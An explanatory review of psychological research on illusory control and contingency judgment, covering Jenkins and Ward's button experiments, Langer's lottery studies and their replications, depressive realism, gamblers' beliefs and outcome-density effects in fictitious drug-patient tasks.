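A person judges whether a pill works by comparing taking it with not taking it. Jenkins and Ward's participants could not make this kind of comparison because they had to press one of two buttons on every trial. They therefore never saw how often the score light would come on if they pressed neither.

Participants did nothing only during the pause between trials, when no light ever came on. Compared with the pause, pressing a button in Problem B did produce the score light 80% of the time, so a rating of 80 would be correct. The instructions instead defined control as the ability to produce either light at will, but a person can repeat that definition correctly and still answer the more familiar question of whether pressing made the light come on. Jenkins and Ward recognized this problem and suggested that people might judge better if the action stood out against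 a background of no action, and the outcome against a background in which nothing happened.

In 1980, Jenkins and Lorraine Allan compared the two-button task with one in which people could either press a single button or leave it alone. According to Wasserman and Shaklee, the bias towards high ratings for frequent outcomes was smaller with one button but still present. Having to choose between two buttons therefore explains only part of the original result. Ratings did follow the contingency in the radio wire and space bar tasks, where people could choose not to act, but those tasks differed from Jenkins and Ward's in other ways.

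People did better with one button than with two. A likely reason is that the trials without a press show them the base rate, which helps even if they give those trials too little weight. Beyth-Marom's finding that people read a relationship more narrowly when the two things are simply present or absent might have suggested that they would do better with two buttons, since two buttons have equal standing, while a single button is either pressed or not.

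They see the base rate only if they hold back often enough. Hannah, Allan and Siegel (2007), in *The consequences of surrendering a degree of freedom to the participant*, studied how much this matters in the one-button task, which Alloy and Abramson had also used in their 1979 study of depressed students. The participant has three seconds to click a button or let it disappear, and then a light bulb comes on or stays dark. How often the bulb lights up overall depends partly on the participant:

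overall frequency of the outcome = ΔP × share of trials with a click + base rate

Suppose that ΔP is 0.5 and the base rate is 0.25. A person who clicks on 90% of trials will see the bulb light up on 70% of all trials, and a person who clicks on 30% will see it light up on only 40%. Both face the same contingency, but if they judge control by success, the one who clicks more will report more control.

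With a null contingency, clicking more often does not make the bulb light up more often, but it leaves fewer trials without a click from which to learn the base rate. Hannah and colleagues simulated blocks of 40 trials, 1,000 times for each combination of settings. The average contingency in the simulated blocks matched the programmed one, but single blocks varied considerably. With a null contingency, they varied least when the simulated participant clicked on half the trials. So for some people in a one-button experiment, the bulb actually does light up more or less often when they click than when they don't, purely by chance, and those who click nearly all the time are the most likely to see a large difference.

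## Lottery tickets and coin tosses: the illusion of control

Someone who has pressed two buttons 60 times can compare how often each one worked, but someone with a lottery ticket has only one draw and nothing to compare. If they know that every ticket has the same chance and still expect to do better, their error cannot come from miscounting cases. The psychologist Ellen Langer studied this kind of error in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), which gave the phenomenon its name. She defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant.

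Langer defined the illusion of control in terms of expected success, whereas Jenkins and Ward asked about influence. A person who expects to win because they feel lucky has an illusion of control by Langer's definition, even if they don't think their actions will affect the draw. Some later experimenters measured expected success and others measured perceived influence, and their results do not always agree.

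### Skill cues in games of chance

Langer's explanation starts from tasks that depend on skill. In such tasks it helps to choose your own approach, size up the competition, know the equipment and get involved by practising or thinking ahead. People learn to feel more confident when they can do these things. Langer predicted that the same four features (choice, competition, familiarity and involvement) would also make people more confident in games of chance, where these features do not affect the outcome.

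In her first study, participants cut cards against another person, and the higher card won. The opponent acted confidently with some participants and nervously with others. Participants bet more money against the nervous opponent. This would be sensible in tennis, but nerves have no effect on which card a person turns up.

Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best-known study, in which 53 office workers bought lottery tickets for $1 each. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and the experimenter handed the other 26 a card matched to one that somebody in the first group had chosen. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked each person to name a price. People who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average,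 and people who had not wanted $1.96. The choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell at all, as Monson, James and colleagues (2024) note in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*

Three of the other studies concerned familiarity, practice and the passing of time. Chodzyńska and Polak (2020) describe a raffle with 26 tickets and one winner, in which participants either chose a ticket or received one at random, and only some tickets carried familiar letters. In another study, people played an unfamiliar game of chance with or without practice, and either responded themselves or had someone else respond for them. In the third, Langer asked people with lottery tickets at a racetrack, at different times, how confident they were.

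Her last study dealt with involvement. Some participants learned their three-digit lottery number one digit at a time over three days, and others learned it all at once. On the day of the draw, the experimenter offered to exchange their ticket for one in another lottery with an obviously better chance of winning. Of those who had learned their number gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Keeping the ticket meant giving up a better chance of winning, which is harder to defend than asking a high price for a ticket. Langer reported that all six studies supported her prediction.

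### What a high price means

In 1995, Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber ran four experiments to replicate the lottery result and a similar finding by Nichols and colleagues, and all four failed. They found no earlier replication of the football-card study in social psychology or decision theory. They suggested that the two positive reports might be the published exceptions among many unreported failures, though they also thought the effect might appear only under certain conditions. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoting them in *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), asked why he had believed Langer's result so readily. One reason was that people clearly overestimate their control in everyday life. That makes the general claim plausible, but it doesn't show that choosing a ticket has the effect Langer described.

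Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that a high asking price need not reflect a belief about the odds. People who pick a card with their favourite football player may like it more. Matching the cards between the two groups does not remove this problem, because the second group received cards that somebody else had liked. People may also expect to regret selling a ticket that then wins, probably more so if they picked it themselves. They could reasonably ask for more money for this reason while knowing that the ticket was no better than any other.

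The liking explanation does not apply to the study with the three-digit numbers, since nobody chose their number. The regret explanation does apply, because people who had waited three days for their number might well have minded more if they gave it up and it won. But participants who learned their number gradually also said they were more confident of winning, which regret does not explain.

To avoid these problems, Klusowski and colleagues mostly asked people how likely they were to win or had them bet money on it. They ran 17 experiments, most of them online, with 10,825 participants in total. All were preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a design and analysis before collecting the data. In each, some participants chose between equally good options, such as numbers in a fair lottery, and others received one at random. Two of the first nine experiments used chocolates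 that looked the same, to test whether choosing raised people's hopes when the outcome was a matter of taste. The table gives average results from six of the nine. The last column is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one.

| What participants chose or received | Measure | Chosen | Assigned | Difference |
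|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers from 1 to 6 | Felt likelihood of winning (1–9) | 5.49 | 5.45 | 0.02 |
| One number from 1 to 6 | Money bet | $0.21 | $0.21 | 0.00 |
| A colour on a roulette wheel | Money bet | $0.12 | $0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two numbers that both had to win | Money bet | $0.26 | $0.28 | −0.12 |
| One number with unknown odds | Money bet | $0.27 | $0.26 | 0.03 |
| A chocolate, eaten in the laboratory | Expected satisfaction (1–9) | 6.03 | 5.94 | 0.04 |

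None of these differences was reliable. The first experiment had 794 participants, enough to make an effect larger than about 0.16 unlikely. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *Click'n'Roll*, had also found no illusion of control when participants' earnings depended on their decisions, and they note that economists have generally found little or no sign of it.

Klusowski and colleagues also tested whether their questions and bets could detect a real effect of choice, and found that they did when choice was useful. They repeated the lottery with numbers whose chances of winning ranged from 10% to 60%. Participants who could choose bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for those who could not. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents. Similarly, choosing between labelled chocolates raised expected satisfaction (7.84 against 6.04), while choosing between unlabelled ones did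 not.

### Believing first and choosing afterwards

Choice did seem to matter in the next four experiments. Participants saw two, three or four identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar, and stated the probability that it was in theirs. With three boxes, the average estimate was 35.6% among people who had chosen their box and 32.1% among those who had not. The differences with two and four boxes were smaller but in the same direction. Between 76% and 85% of participants, depending on the experiment, stated exactly the correct probability.

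Klusowski and colleagues argue that such a difference can arise even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose that a quarter of people believe from the start that one of the three boxes has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, while everyone else thinks the boxes are equal. If all of them may choose, the believers take their favourite, and the average estimate for one's own box is

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 37.5%

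If the experimenter hands out boxes at random, only one believer in three gets their favourite, so the believers' average is (50 + 25 + 25)/3 = 33.3%, the same as everyone else's. The choosers are 4.2 points more optimistic only because choosing let some of them act on a belief they already had.

If choosing a box also creates such beliefs by making people think more highly of it, their estimate for the box they consider most likely to win, whether or not it is their own, should be higher after they choose. In the last two experiments, some people gave estimates before they had a box, some after choosing one and some after receiving one at random.

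| Average estimate for the favourite box | Before having a box | After choosing | After receiving one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (599 people) | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Second experiment (598 people) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |

The estimates were no higher after choosing. Between a quarter and a third of the people asked beforehand gave unequal probabilities, although the instructions said that all boxes had the same chance. The test would be more convincing if choosers in these two experiments had clearly been more optimistic about their own box, but the differences were only 1.0 and 0.4 points and could be due to chance. However, Klusowski and colleagues also looked at people's favourite boxes in the four earlier experiments, where the choosers' optimism was clearer, and found no sign that choosing had raised the estimates.

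One result fits this account less well. When people in the three-box experiment rated all the boxes, those who had received a box at random gave it an average of only 30.4%. If only earlier beliefs mattered, the average would be one third, because a random box is as likely to be a person's least favourite as their favourite. Perhaps some people were suspicious of a box that someone else had picked for them. The average did not fall below one third in the last two experiments, where it was 34.6% and 35.8%.

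Monson and colleagues repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave uneven probabilities, compared with 22.2% of those who had received a box and 20.7% of those who did not have one yet. When people who chose a box were compared with those who received one, the data were 50 times more probable if choosing made no difference than if it did. When they were compared with people who had no box yet, the data were 22 times more probable if choosing made no difference. These results are evidence that choice has no effect in this task, not just a failure to find an effect.

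Monson and colleagues also asked participants about superstitions that don't require any action, such as belief in horoscopes or fate. People who scored higher on these beliefs were much more likely to give uneven probabilities. Some of this link may come from inattentive participants, since someone who clicks at random will often give uneven probabilities and agree with statements about horoscopes. The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension check or admitted to not paying attention, but these checks don't catch everyone.

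Wohl and Enzle (2002), however, found in *The deployment of personal luck* that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and rate their chance of winning higher. This may have the same explanation as the result with the boxes, because a person who considers one option luckier will pick it when allowed to. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing in itself changes very little, but they think Klusowski and colleagues may have attacked a simplified version of Langer's theory. Real lottery players choose birthdays, or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, because of beliefs they already hold. For Langer, choice was only one of several things that could strengthen the feeling that a game involves more than chance.

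This defence gives up the claim that made the football-card study famous, that choosing a ticket makes people think it more likely to win. Klusowski and colleagues did not test the theory's other claims, about competition, familiarity and involvement, and the evidence for those effects still comes largely from small, older studies. Even those effects may appear only when people play once. According to *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, Koehler, Gibbs and Hogarth found in 1994 that the illusion did not hold up well over repeated gambles.

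### Early wins at heads or tails

Langer and Jane Roth studied another cue in 1975, the order in which wins and losses arrive. Participants called heads or tails on 30 coin tosses while the coin was in the air. The experimenters had fixed the results in advance so that everyone was right 15 times. One group had 10 of their wins in the first 15 tosses, another had 10 in the last 15, and a third had wins spread evenly. Afterwards, the people who had won early rated themselves better at predicting tosses, remembered more correct calls and expected more in the next 100 tosses than the other groups did.

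Langer and Roth proposed that people who start well conclude that they have some skill, and then put later losses down to chance. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stefan and David found that the order of outcomes had an average effect of 0.89 standard deviations, the largest of any cue they compared. But this figure came from only four studies with 312 people in total.

*Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered online replication with 289 people and the same sequences of wins and losses. An animated woman replaced the experimenter and asked "Heads or tails?" On average, people with early wins recalled 1.5 more correct calls out of 30 than people with late wins, and expected 5.7 more in the next 100 tosses. The researchers had predicted differences on all five questions, but none of the five reached the threshold they had set for strong evidence.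 In an unplanned analysis that added the five answers together, the difference between early and late wins was 0.40 standard deviations.

Eben and colleagues ran two further experiments, each with about 600 people, and made the combined score their planned measure. This time the evidence passed the threshold in both, with a difference of 0.31 each time. So the order of wins does influence these judgments, but only about a third as much as the meta-analysis suggested. In the second experiment, people then called another 24 tosses, with wins and losses in random order. Afterward, those with early wins no longer rated themselves reliably higher than the others did.

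An online coin may also be less convincing than a real one, because people online could assume that a program decided the result, whereas Langer and Roth's participants watched someone flip the coin and might have thought they could see how it would land. Even the group with early wins estimated their success, on average, at slightly below chance. The early wins made people less pessimistic about guessing, but by Langer's definition the typical participant had no illusion of control.

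Another problem is that none of the questions is about whether the person could influence the coin. Four are about ability or expected success. One is about memory, and people may remember the first wins better because they came first. Presson and Benassi had already objected in their 1996 meta-analysis that many supposed measures of the illusion of control measured something related instead.

Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, measured memory and control separately. Their 334 participants bet on a computer footballer's free kicks, choosing the player and the corner of the goal. The choices made no difference, and everyone saw 8 goals in 48 kicks. Afterwards, participants rated how far reasons such as skill, practice or a knack for making luck go their way explained their wins. Those whose goals came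 mostly at the end gave the highest ratings for skill and practice. The order of the goals did not affect ratings for luck or the number of goals people remembered.

Late wins thus had the effect that Langer and Roth found for early ones, probably because a success rate that rises over time looks like learning. Eben and colleagues' second experiment supports this explanation. People with late wins tended to expect more improvement with practice than people with early wins did, although the pattern was reversed on the other four questions. Early wins seem to affect how well people think they guess, while late wins seem to affect whether they think guessing is a skill they can acquire.

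### Too little control as well as too much

Nearly all these experimenters gave participants no control, so on a scale that starts at zero, any mistake was an overestimate. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore (2011) therefore varied how much control people had. Participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of the screen, and how often the click worked depended on the condition. According to Collins's post, also titled *The illusion of the illusion of control*, people overestimated their control when the click worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when the click worked 85% of the time, and judged it accurately when the click always worked.

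Imprecise judgment alone can produce errors in both directions. For example, people might miss the true figure by 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, guessing too high as often as too low.

| True control | Low estimate | High estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (cannot go lower) | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 (cannot go lower) | 35 | 17.5 |
| 85 | 65 | 100 (cannot go higher) | 82.5 |

People who are unsure also tend to give answers near the middle of the scale, which raises low estimates and lowers high ones further. These are regressive estimates, meaning that they fall closer to the average than the truth does. Nobody in this example has any wish to feel in control, yet an experimenter who tested only the first row would report an illusion of control. When a click works every time there is little to be unsure about, which may be why those judgments were accurate. (The students who judged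 the buzzing radio, however, underrated even a perfect contingency.)

However, imprecision cannot explain everything. Jenkins and Ward's participants claimed far more control over useless buttons when the "score" light came on often than when it was rare, but noise around a true value of zero would give similar averages in both cases. Noise would also not explain any difference between people with early and late wins, since their true control was identical. Gino and colleagues' argument therefore weakens the evidence from average ratings above zero much more than the evidence from comparisons between conditions.

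The paper's data are also in question. In June 2023, Harvard University placed Gino on leave and asked journals to retract four other articles she had co-authored, because of concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university. This paper is listed in Many Co-Authors, a project in which some of her co-authors set out where the data in their joint papers came from. Moore states there that Gino handled all of the paper's data files. He also reports that a preregistered replication of the second of its three studies produced results that largely agree with the original. The point about the two ends of the scale is arithmetic and does not depend on her data.

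### What gamblers believe

Langer did not study regular gamblers, but gambling researchers soon took up her idea. According to Clark and Wohl, Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec began in the 1980s with coin tosses and dice, and struggled to replicate her effects on confidence and betting. Their results with regular gamblers were also unclear. But when they talked to participants afterwards, they heard many misunderstandings about chance. They then asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while playing a slot machine or roulette, and classed most of the gamblers' remarks about the game as irrational or mistaken.

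Studies using questionnaires developed from this work consistently find that people who believe more strongly that they can control games of chance tend to have more gambling problems. In Monson and colleagues' experiment, too, people with more severe gambling problems were more likely to give the boxes uneven odds. But having gambled in the past year made no difference by itself, and when the researchers controlled for superstition, recreational gamblers gave uneven odds less often than non-gamblers. Studies of this kind cannot show whether mistaken beliefs lead to heavy gambling or result from it.

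Manufacturers give gambling machines features that make players feel more in control. Some slot machines have a button for stopping the reels, although the machine has already determined the result by the time they spin. Poker, blackjack and sports betting are harder to classify because skill does affect the results, so a player who overrates their skill is exaggerating a real influence. In one study Clark and Wohl describe, people with gambling problems also overestimated how well a fictitious medicine worked after watching a series of cases, which suggests that the tendency reflects a more general way of judging causes.

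A false belief in control can also be helpful. When patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety, they felt less anxious and had fewer symptoms if they had a dial that they believed could reduce the gas, though it did nothing. For gamblers playing against the house, the same belief is a reason to keep betting, and so they lose more money. Therapists therefore often try to correct it as part of cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard treatment for gambling disorder, but trials of this component alone have had mixed results. Robert Williams and Dennis Connolly tried a statistics course for undergraduates that included the mathematics of gambling. The students did better on an end-of-term test but did not gamble any less.

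## Depressed students and the green light: are sad people more accurate?

In their 1979 paper *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students: Sadder but Wiser?*, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson tested the theory of learned helplessness, which Martin Seligman had proposed as an explanation of depression. According to the theory, depressed people have come to expect that nothing they do makes a difference, so they should underrate their control even when they have some.

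Alloy and Abramson sorted students with the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire about recent symptoms, and counted those who scored 9 or more out of 63 as depressed. Such a score is a sign of low mood, not a diagnosis. Each student then did 40 trials of the one-button task, with a green light as the outcome, and rated from 0 to 100 how much control the button had given them.

### Four experiments with one button

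Students had real control in the first experiment and none in the second. In the last two, they either won or lost money during the task.

| Experiment | Contingency | What varied | Nondepressed students' ratings | Depressed students' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | How much pressing mattered | Fairly accurate | Fairly accurate |
| 2 | 0 | Light on in 25% or 75% of trials | Too high when the light was frequent | Fairly accurate |
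| 3 | 0 | Winning or losing money | Too high when winning | Fairly accurate |
| 4 | Positive | Winning or losing money | Too low when losing | Fairly accurate |

The results of the first experiment conflicted with helplessness theory, because the depressed students did not underrate their control. In the second, the nondepressed students made the error that Jenkins and Ward had found with two buttons. They claimed control over a light that came on often, but not over one that came on rarely. The depressed students' ratings were much closer to zero, though not exactly zero.

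Alloy and Abramson's finding became known as *depressive realism*, and psychologists at first mostly explained it by motives. People protect their self-esteem by taking credit for good results and avoiding blame for bad ones. On this view, nondepressed people claim control over the light when they are winning and disclaim it when they are losing, and depressed people lack this bias. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the experiments with money, in which nondepressed students judged the same contingency differently depending on whether they won or lost.

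If people overrate their control because it feels good, a reward for accuracy should reduce the error. In the doctoral dissertation *Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, Tang offered students money for accurate judgments. The nondepressed students became more accurate immediately afterward but went back to overestimating on later tasks. The improvement fits the motivational account, but the money may also have made them attend more closely to the trials, which would improve even judgments that had nothing to do with self-esteem.

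### What happens between the trials

Most of these experiments had a pause after each trial, during which nobody could press the button and the light stayed off. A person who looks back on the whole session may count these pauses in cell d of the table, as times with no press and no light. Pressing then seems to help, as it did in Jenkins and Ward's task when pressing was compared with the pause.

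Suppose a student presses on 20 of 40 trials, and the light comes on in 75% of trials with or without a press. The four cells are 15, 5, 15 and 5, and ΔP is zero. If the student also counts each of the 40 pauses as a case of "no press, no light", cell d grows from 5 to 45. The rate of the light without a press falls from 15/20 to 15/60, and ΔP becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The student may count longer pauses several times each, since a 15-second pause, for example, is as long as five 3-second chances to press.

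| Light comes on in | ΔP, pauses left out | ΔP, each pause counted once | ΔP, each pause counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of trials | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 25% of trials | 0 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

So pauses should raise ratings of control most when they are long and the light is frequent. Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *Depressive realism and outcome density bias in contingency judgments*, tested this in two experiments that varied how long the pauses were and how often the light came on. Depressed and nondepressed people differed only when the pauses were long and the light was frequent. With short pauses or a rare light, nondepressed people did not overestimate their control. Depressed people's ratings did not rise with longer pauses.

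In *Depressive realism and the effect of intertrial interval on judgements* (2007), Msetfi, Murphy and Simpson tested whether the pauses were responsible or just the longer session. Nondepressed students' ratings of null contingencies rose when the pauses were longer, but not when only the session was longer. Neither change affected the depressed students. In two further experiments with positive and negative contingencies, depressed students also seemed less sensitive to differences in contingency.

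These results cast doubt on the word "realism". Someone who pays little attention to the background will look accurate when the background is misleading and inaccurate when it is informative. Msetfi and colleagues therefore regard depressive realism as consistent with the older view that depression distorts thinking. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* goes further, arguing that the nondepressed participants were right to report some control, because the pauses raise the contingency between pressing and the light.

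Whether sad people are more accurate depends on whether the pauses between trials should count as cases. Students were asked to judge the effect of pressing compared with not pressing, but during a pause they could not press and the light could not come on. A pause therefore gives no information about what would have happened if a student had not pressed on a trial. Counting pauses is an error in the laboratory, though in everyday life the times when nobody acts are often a fair comparison.

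### Pressing less often

Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2009), in *Depressive Realism*, suggested another explanation, that depressed people do better in such tasks because they tend to be passive. Someone who seldom presses gets fewer chance pairings of press and light, and sees more of what happens without a press.

In one experiment, 66 anonymous internet volunteers tried to keep a computer screen blue. After each of 50 one-second blue flashes, the screen went black, and they could press the space bar to try to bring the blue back. The instructions said the blue would return at once if they did this right and after five seconds if they did it wrong. In fact, the program had fixed the sequence in advance, with short gaps about three-quarters of the time, so pressing had no effect. The 25 volunteers who scored 9 or more on the depression questionnaire pressed on fewer trials and reported less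 control than the other 41. People who pressed more also reported more control (correlation of 0.32).

Depression, pressing and ratings were thus all related, but this did not show whether pressing explained the link between the other two. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) tested this in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* by repeating the experiment with 49 psychology students. Depression scores predicted lower ratings of control, with a standardized coefficient of −0.27, meaning that students whose depression scores were one standard deviation higher gave ratings 0.27 standard deviations lower on average. When the researchers adjusted for how often each student pressed, this coefficient shrank to −0.06, while pressing frequency still predicted ratings, at 0.40. However, the original link of −0.27 fell just short of statistical significance, so there was not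 much of an effect to explain.

In a second study, with 198 internet users, Blanco and colleagues encouraged some people to press often and told others to press on only half the trials so that they could find out whether they had control. If depression lowers ratings only by making people passive, setting their level of activity through instructions should remove its effect. Depression scores indeed no longer predicted ratings (the coefficient was 0.01), but how often people pressed did (0.33).

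This result is weaker than it looks. Every group received instructions, so these volunteers might have shown no depressive realism even without them. The instructions did change behaviour, with one group pressing on 65% of trials and the other on 48%, but the average ratings were 30.5 and 26.1. Each average is uncertain by about three points, so chance could easily produce that gap. Most of the evidence that pressing raises ratings therefore comes from differences among individuals, and people who already believe that the space bar works may press it more often.

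Matute and colleagues suggest passivity as a complement to the other explanations, which seems reasonable. The pauses and the number of presses could both matter, but neither alone explains why nondepressed students gave different ratings when they won money than when they lost it.

### How large is the effect?

All these explanations assume a reliable difference between depressed and nondepressed people. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies of control and other judgments, with 7,305 participants in total. Depressed people were less biased than nondepressed people by 0.07 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen nondepressed person would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen depressed person about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if the groups did not differ. Both groups were too positive relative to the truth, depressed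 people by 0.14 standard deviations and nondepressed people by 0.29.

Ten years later, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) published *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, a preregistered replication of the second green-light experiment. They recruited 134 undergraduates and 246 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and then saw either a light bulb or a black box. For one group the bulb appeared in a quarter of the rounds, and for another in three-quarters, whether or not they pressed. A third group had some real control.

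Depressive symptoms did not predict how much control people wrongly claimed. They also did not predict overconfidence, which Dev and colleagues measured by having people estimate their scores on an intelligence test. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, the online participants with more symptoms tended to overestimate their control, the reverse of the 1979 result, though the researchers thought anxiety might be responsible.

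A sample of 380 people is large enough to detect an effect like the one Alloy and Abramson reported, but far too small to detect the difference of 0.07 standard deviations in the meta-analysis. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require about 3,200 people in each of two groups. Dev and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a strong form of depressive realism, but it doesn't rule out an effect too weak to matter to anybody judging their own control.

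In an interview for Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy objected that the team had repeated only the second of her four experiments, the one with the least robust findings. She also said that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions, and that it "simply isn't true that depressed people are more accurate" in general. Her first point is fair, since nobody in the replication won or lost money. But the second experiment is the one that resembles the standard illusion of control, and a claim limited to certain conditions is much narrower than the one that made the 1979 paper famous.

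The most recent meta-analysis gives some support to the narrower claim. *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) combined 151 samples totaling 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate overall, by 0.09 standard deviations. Depressive realism was more likely in tasks about control or contingency, in complex tasks and in judgments about oneself. Severe clinical depression was associated with less accurate judgment.

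Yeung and colleagues also found that researchers who did not mention depressive realism in their papers were more likely to find depressed people inaccurate. Researchers who look for the effect may choose tasks that favour it, or may be more likely to publish when they find it. Since most work on judgments of control builds on the 1979 paper, these choices could account for part of depressed people's advantage in these tasks.

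### Patients with a diagnosis

*Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) reports an experiment with psychiatric patients who met the criteria for major depression. If depression itself makes people accurate, these patients should do at least as well as students with a low mood. They underestimated their control when they had some, as helplessness theory had predicted. When they had none, they were less likely than other people to overestimate it, but largely because they underestimated how often the light had come on. Someone who judges control by success and underestimates the number of successes will come closer to the correct answer of zero without understanding the situation any better.

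Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell (2018), in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, tried to create the conditions most likely to produce the effect. They interviewed volunteers and selected 28 with a current major depressive episode and 39 without. The depressed volunteers also had to score at least 14 on a later edition of the Beck questionnaire, so some of the students whom Alloy and Abramson called depressed would probably not have qualified. The pauses lasted 15 seconds, and the light came on in 30 of the 40 trials, whatever the participant did.

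Venkatesh and colleagues also tested whether depressed people might ignore the pauses because they spend them brooding on their troubles. Before the task, half of the participants thought about the causes and meaning of their feelings, and the other half pictured neutral things such as the layout of a classroom. If brooding keeps people from counting the pauses, the depressed participants who had just brooded should have given the lowest ratings, but they did not. Neither mood nor brooding made a reliable difference, and every group claimed control it did not have.

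The study had about 14 depressed people in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Participants were also told not to press on every trial, which may have reduced any difference in activity between the depressed and the nondepressed. Still, people whose depression was much more serious than the students' low mood clearly showed the illusion.

Venkatesh and colleagues cite the 2012 meta-analysis, in which depressed people overestimated their control by 0.53 standard deviations and nondepressed people by 0.60. Depression therefore removes at most a small part of the error, and the motive to protect self-esteem can't be the main cause unless depressed people have it nearly as strongly as everyone else. Cobbs's dissertation compared clinically depressed and nondepressed people and found that both groups seemed to base their ratings on how often the light came on. Both overestimated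 their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

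## A worthless drug that seems to work: frequent treatment and frequent recovery

If mood and self-esteem explain so little of the illusion, the next place to look is the evidence itself, and above all how often each of the two events occurs. The fictitious-patient task suits this purpose because the experimenter can choose all four counts. García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2024), in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, give a set of 48 patients that typically produces a strong illusion:

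| | Recovered | Still ill |
|---|---|---|
| **Took the drug** | 27 | 9 |
| **Did not take it** | 9 | 3 |

Torres and colleagues showed people 48 patients one at a time. Of the 36 who took the drug, 27 recovered, and of the 12 who did not take it, 9 recovered. Both rates are 75%, so ΔP is zero. People then rated how strongly the drug and recovery were connected on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 3% gave the correct rating of zero, while 87% chose 50 or more.

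All the shortcuts that could explain the nurses' answers wrongly suggest that the drug works. Cell a is the largest, recoveries outnumber failures among treated patients by 27 to 9, and there are 30 confirming cases against 18 disconfirming ones. The untreated patients, who provide the only comparison, make up a quarter of the records, and just three of them stayed ill. The counts look this way because three-quarters of the patients took the drug and three-quarters recovered. Either frequency alone might be enough to mislead people, or both might be needed.

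### Raising one frequency at a time

Psychologists speak of an *outcome-density effect* when judgments rise as the outcome becomes more frequent, although the contingency stays the same. In the *cause-density effect*, they rise as the putative cause becomes more frequent. To find out how the two combine, Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2013) gave four groups of 27 people a null contingency to judge. The cause occurred on 80% of trials for half of the people and on 20% for the others, and the outcome varied in the same way. Out of 100 trials, the four combinations give these counts:

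| Cause occurs on | Outcome occurs on | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 20% | 80% | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 80% | 20% | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2025) report in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* that people gave higher ratings when the outcome was frequent, whether the cause was frequent or rare. The frequency of the cause made only a small difference, and only when the outcome was frequent. A second experiment, which used geometrical figures instead of a realistic story, gave similar results.

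These results fit poorly with two of the shortcuts. A person who weighed confirming against disconfirming cases would see equally strong relations in the first and last rows, because each has 68 confirming cases. A person who judged by cell a alone would rate the second and third rows the same, since both have 16 coincidences, but the results imply a higher rating for the second. Comparing successes (a) with failures (b) fits better, since successes outnumber failures only in the first two rows, by 48 in the first and 12 in the second.

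Groups of 27 are small, but Shankar and colleagues ran a larger test with 85 people in Britain. Each person judged four drugs, two in one session and two in another at least three days later. For each drug, they saw 40 patients, who were equally likely to recover whether or not they took it. In one session, half of the patients took the drug, and the recovery rate was high for one drug and low for the other. In the other session, half of the patients recovered, and the share who took the drug was high for one drug and low for the other.

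| What varied | a | b | c | d | Average rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of patients recovered | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 43.7 |
| 20% of patients recovered | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 18.6 |
| 80% of patients took the drug | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 43.5 |
| 20% of patients took the drug | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 31.3 |

Making recovery common raised the average rating by 25 points, and making treatment common raised it by 12. The second result is hard to explain by a comparison of a with b, because successes and failures among treated patients were equal in both of the last two rows. The number of coincidences must have mattered too, but it wasn't the only other factor, since the two sets with four coincidences received quite different ratings. People rated the drug lower when 16 patients had taken it without recovering than when only four had.

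The cause-density effect was also less stable than the outcome-density effect. It was 19 points among people who judged the rare and the frequent treatment in their first session, but only 6 points, and not reliable, among people who judged them in their second. The outcome-density effect was 28 points in the first session and 22 in the second. People who had already seen one drug with many recoveries and one with few may have judged the later drugs by comparison with those two.

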